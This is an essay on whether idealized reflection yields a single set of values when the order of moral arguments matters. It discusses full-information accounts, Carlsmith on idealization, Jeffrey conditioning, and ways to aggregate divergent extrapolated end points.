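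A longer discussion may change people's views more. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment in which some students in university philosophy classes studied arguments against eating meat and others studied charitable giving. Afterward, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second. The share of the first group's campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. The students also discussed the topic with one another, so social pressure may explain some of the change.

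If reasons usually had as little effect as they did in Stanley's experiments, their order would hardly matter. But this would do little to help Yudkowsky's proposal, because people's final values would then be close to the ones they started with, including any mistakes. First answers are also partly noise, since participants reversed about one verdict in seven within a week when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their questions. If someone's first answer is a slip, and they then favor the reasons for it, the slip could become a settled opinion.

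Few studies have directly tested whether the order of moral arguments matters. The closest evidence comes from research on persuasion. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell had people read the two sides of a lawsuit over damages. The first side had an advantage when people read both sides together and gave their opinion a week later. The second side had the advantage when people read the two sides a week apart and answered immediately after the second. Memory probably explains part of this effect of timing. However, the participants were judging one lawsuit rather than revising their values.

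A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear two moral arguments in either order, then measure how each group weighs the relevant considerations. If the groups differed initially, that would show that order matters, but it wouldn't show that their reasoning isn't confluent. To show that, the experimenters would have to give both groups the best replies to each argument, wait a few weeks and find that the difference remained. Even then, the groups might not have heard an argument that would bring them together.

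### Would full information bring the paths together?

People may reach different conclusions partly because they reflect on incomplete information. Long before Yudkowsky's essay, philosophers proposed to remedy this with full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. These accounts mostly concern a person's own good, not moral right and wrong, but they raise the same question of whether ideal conditions produce a single answer.

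In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed a version based on what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels unwell and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

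Lonnie's case is easy because he already wants to feel better and only lacks a fact about how to do so. Critics focused on harder cases, in which information would have to change what someone values for its own sake. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can affect a person's desires differently depending on how the person represents them, for example in words or in pictures. If there is no single ideally vivid representation, "full information" doesn't pick out a single set of desires. Framing would then still be a problem under the ideal conditions that were supposed to remove it.

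Facts about what a life is like may be especially hard to convey in words. In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky discusses a father who supports female circumcision, and says we should imagine him understanding the different lives his daughter could lead as fully as if he had lived them himself. A commenter replies that even someone who was reincarnated with their memories intact would probably perceive the lives differently depending on the order in which they lived them.

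David Sobel examined this difficulty in 1994. If an adviser experiences several lives in turn, the earlier ones affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers a modern city can't experience an Amish life as a person who has known nothing else would. Sobel also considered having the adviser forget each life before starting the next, and then recover all the memories at once. This stops one life from affecting the experience of another, but the adviser still has to compare them from some point of view, and it isn't clear which.

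Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that one person may be unable to combine all these points of view. To understand a life of unquestioning religious devotion from the inside, for instance, someone might need a character that prevents them from fully appreciating a sceptic's life. An adviser with a character flexible enough for both might be so unlike the original person that it would be unclear why the adviser's preferences should carry any authority. Don Loeb argued the same year that a person's informed desires could depend on how they acquired the information, including the order in which they learned it.

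A defender could require the adviser to know only the relevant facts. That would make the adviser more like the person, and it works well for Lonnie's drink. For Nina's judge, somebody would have to decide whether the relevant facts include what it is like to be left waiting at the roadside, and how vividly to present them.

### Choosing the procedure

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the general view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. Carlsmith sees the view's appeal, since it explains how someone can be wrong about their own values, but he doubts that it can supply a privileged standard.

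Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary AI whose code contains an instruction to maximize paperclips. We could make this AI more intelligent and check that it still followed the instruction, but we wouldn't need to idealize it to learn its values, because we could read them in the code. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such instruction. On this view, a person's values are whatever the idealization produces, so we can't check whether the idealization has preserved them.

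Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. Should the altruist's idealized self read it? The novel looks like brainwashing to the altruist, but after reading it, they would think it had shown them a more compelling way to live.

One possible test of a method of persuasion is whether it would have worked for any message. An orator who could convince people of anything is suspicious. But a novel may persuade people only because of its content, so it could pass the test. People's love for their home towns would fail, since most of them would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

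Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealization procedure. The first is to find one that is best regardless of the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with intuitions about cases. In science, we can justify a preference for simplicity by showing that it leads to accurate theories. If nothing makes values true apart from the procedure itself, we can't justify the procedure this way.

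The second is to use the procedure the person favours now. But people may have conflicting views about how to reflect, and their preferred procedure might be a mistake. For example, someone might choose one that locks in their present beliefs before they have learned much.

The third is to use the procedure the person would favour after idealization. This is circular, since we would need a procedure for idealizing them first. We could look for a procedure that the person would approve of after going through it, but such procedures are too easy to find. Somebody brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to care about paperclips. Adding more checks doesn't help either. If ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, we might ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, and who should check the copies' reasoning.

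Carlsmith allows that a wide range of procedures might lead to similar values. For this to happen, each procedure must give the same result whatever the order of the arguments, and the procedures must also agree with one another. He thinks some agreement is likely, since few of a person's possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium. He concludes that where these selves disagree, people have to decide for themselves which ones to trust. A researcher could ask for that decision and include it in the extraction, but it would be a new choice by the person rather than a discovery about their existing values.

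### Is it a fault if the order matters?

Perhaps an ideal reasoner could be sensitive to order without making a mistake. Philosophers have discussed this in connection with a rule for learning from uncertain evidence. Suppose that a witness makes you more confident of something without making you certain of it. If E is the uncertain statement and q is its new probability, Richard Jeffrey's rule gives the new probability of any other statement H:

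P_new(H) = q × P_old(H | E) + (1 − q) × P_old(H | not E)

Here P_old(H | E) is the probability you previously gave H on the assumption that E is true. You change your confidence in E but not your view of how H depends on E.

Suppose Nina's judge is unsure whether Nina made a solemn promise and whether her friend was relying on it. The judge starts with a 40 per cent probability that both are true, 40 per cent that neither is, and 10 per cent for each one alone, so each statement has a probability of 50 per cent. One report raises the judge's probability that the promise was solemn to 80 per cent. Another lowers the probability that the friend was relying on it to 30 per cent. The table shows the result of applying Jeffrey's rule in each order.

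| Order of the changes | Solemn promise, at the end | Friend relying on it, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Solemn promise to 80%, then reliance to 30% | 63% | 30% |
| Reliance to 30%, then solemn promise to 80% | 80% | 52% |

Each change also affects the probability of the other statement, because the judge thinks friends are more likely to rely on solemn promises. The second change therefore shifts the probability that the first one set. If the judge condemns Nina whenever her friend was more likely than not relying on her, the two orders lead to opposite verdicts.

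Some philosophers considered this a defect in Jeffrey's rule. Marc Lange replied in 2000 that it need not be, because the two rows describe different experiences, not the same ones in a different order. A person's new probability depends on both the experience and what they believed beforehand. In the first row, the report about the promise raises the probability of reliance to 68 per cent, so the report about reliance has to lower it to 30. In the second row, the report about reliance only has to lower it from 50 to 30. That report is therefore much stronger evidence in the first row than in the second.

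We can measure this strength by how much a report changes the odds, meaning the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the first row, the report about reliance divides the odds by about five. If an equally strong report about reliance had come first, it would have lowered the probability from 50 per cent to about 17, rather than 30. An equally strong report about the promise would then have brought the judge to 63 and 30 per cent, as in the first row.

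Lange's reply suggests a defence of people whose moral views depend on the order in which they hear arguments. Hearing one argument may change how a person understands the next. Someone who already believes that we underrate strangers' lives may understand "promises matter only through their effects on lives" differently from someone who doesn't, so it need not be irrational for the argument to affect them differently.

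This defends the person's rationality, but an idealization still has to present the arguments in some order, and the person's final values may depend on that order. With Nina's friend, we could restore agreement by measuring the strength of each report separately from the judge's earlier beliefs. We could also find out whether the friend was relying on her. To do the same for a moral argument, we would need a measure of its proper strength that didn't depend on who was hearing it, but the proposal was supposed to get that measure from the person.

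### What to do with several end points

Yudkowsky's account of moral language has a further problem if there are several end points. In 2011, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that people's values might not cohere when extrapolated. On Yudkowsky's account, "right" would then refer to nothing, but the commenter argued that the word should still mean something. The commenter accepted that the general approach might work with a better definition of extrapolation or coherence.

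Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that an AI should act only where coherence exists. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had already allowed for uncertain results, which it called "spread". That proposal concerns what humanity as a whole would want, but in the 2008 comments he suggested that one could also extrapolate a single person into a spread of outcomes and look for coherence among them.

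The toy program's two end points disagree only when the alternative to one life unit is between 2 and 3 promise units. If we act only where they agree, we get an incomplete ranking, like the one Bernheim and Rangel construct from choices under different frames. This ranking preserves part of the person's values, but no single utility function represents it because it leaves some pairs of options unranked.

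The gap also means that Yudkowsky's comparison between a moral verdict and a half-finished long division applies only to questions on which all of Bob's end points agree. Bob may still be wrong about those questions, but the others have no correct answer for him to reach, at least on this account.

The more the end points agree, the more useful the remaining ranking is. Wei Dai thought that an AI built this way would need a plan in case it stopped without producing an answer. Another commenter asked whether "not act" is a meaningful option for an AI that nobody is powerful enough to oppose. If such an AI leaves a disease to spread, it has effectively made a choice. An ordinary adviser is in an easier position because they can explain the disagreement and let the person decide.

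About a decade later, somebody returned to the thread with a different answer. They described a class of reasonable procedures for reflection, such as simulating 1,000 copies of Paul Christiano living together comfortably and debating what to do until a large majority supported a plan. The commenter agreed that slightly different versions of a procedure might reach different conclusions, but would still be fairly happy to let one chosen at random from this class determine the future, because several answers can be acceptable without all of them being so.

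That is a good reply to the fear that without a unique end point, any answer is acceptable, but it does not show that the person has one utility function. Two draws might each return a complete function, but the functions could differ, and the person's values give no reason to prefer either. Somebody also has to decide which procedures are reasonable enough to include.

A third suggestion in the thread was to weight each basin by the share of starting points and argument orders that lead to it. If the toy program is equally likely to hear either argument first, averaging its end points gives weights of 6 for lives and 2.5 for promises. The table compares the three approaches on the choice between one life unit and 2.5 promise units.

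| Approach | Verdict | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Act only where the end points agree | None | A ranking with gaps |
| Draw an end point at random | Life or promises, with equal chances | A utility function chosen by chance |
| Average the end points | Promises, by 6.25 to 6 | One utility function |

Only averaging gives one utility function without leaving the choice to chance, but the result depends on how we weight the paths. If paths that put argument A first get three-quarters of the weight, the average promise weight falls to 2.25. The promises are then worth about 5.6, which is less than the life unit.

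The average also depends on the scale of each end point. Doubling the first end point's weights, from 6 and 2 to 12 and 4, changes none of its rankings, but the equal average becomes 9 and 3.5. The promises are then worth 8.75, and the life unit, at 9, again outweighs them. So we need a way to compare the strength of preferences across a person's possible future selves before we can average them, just as we would with different people.
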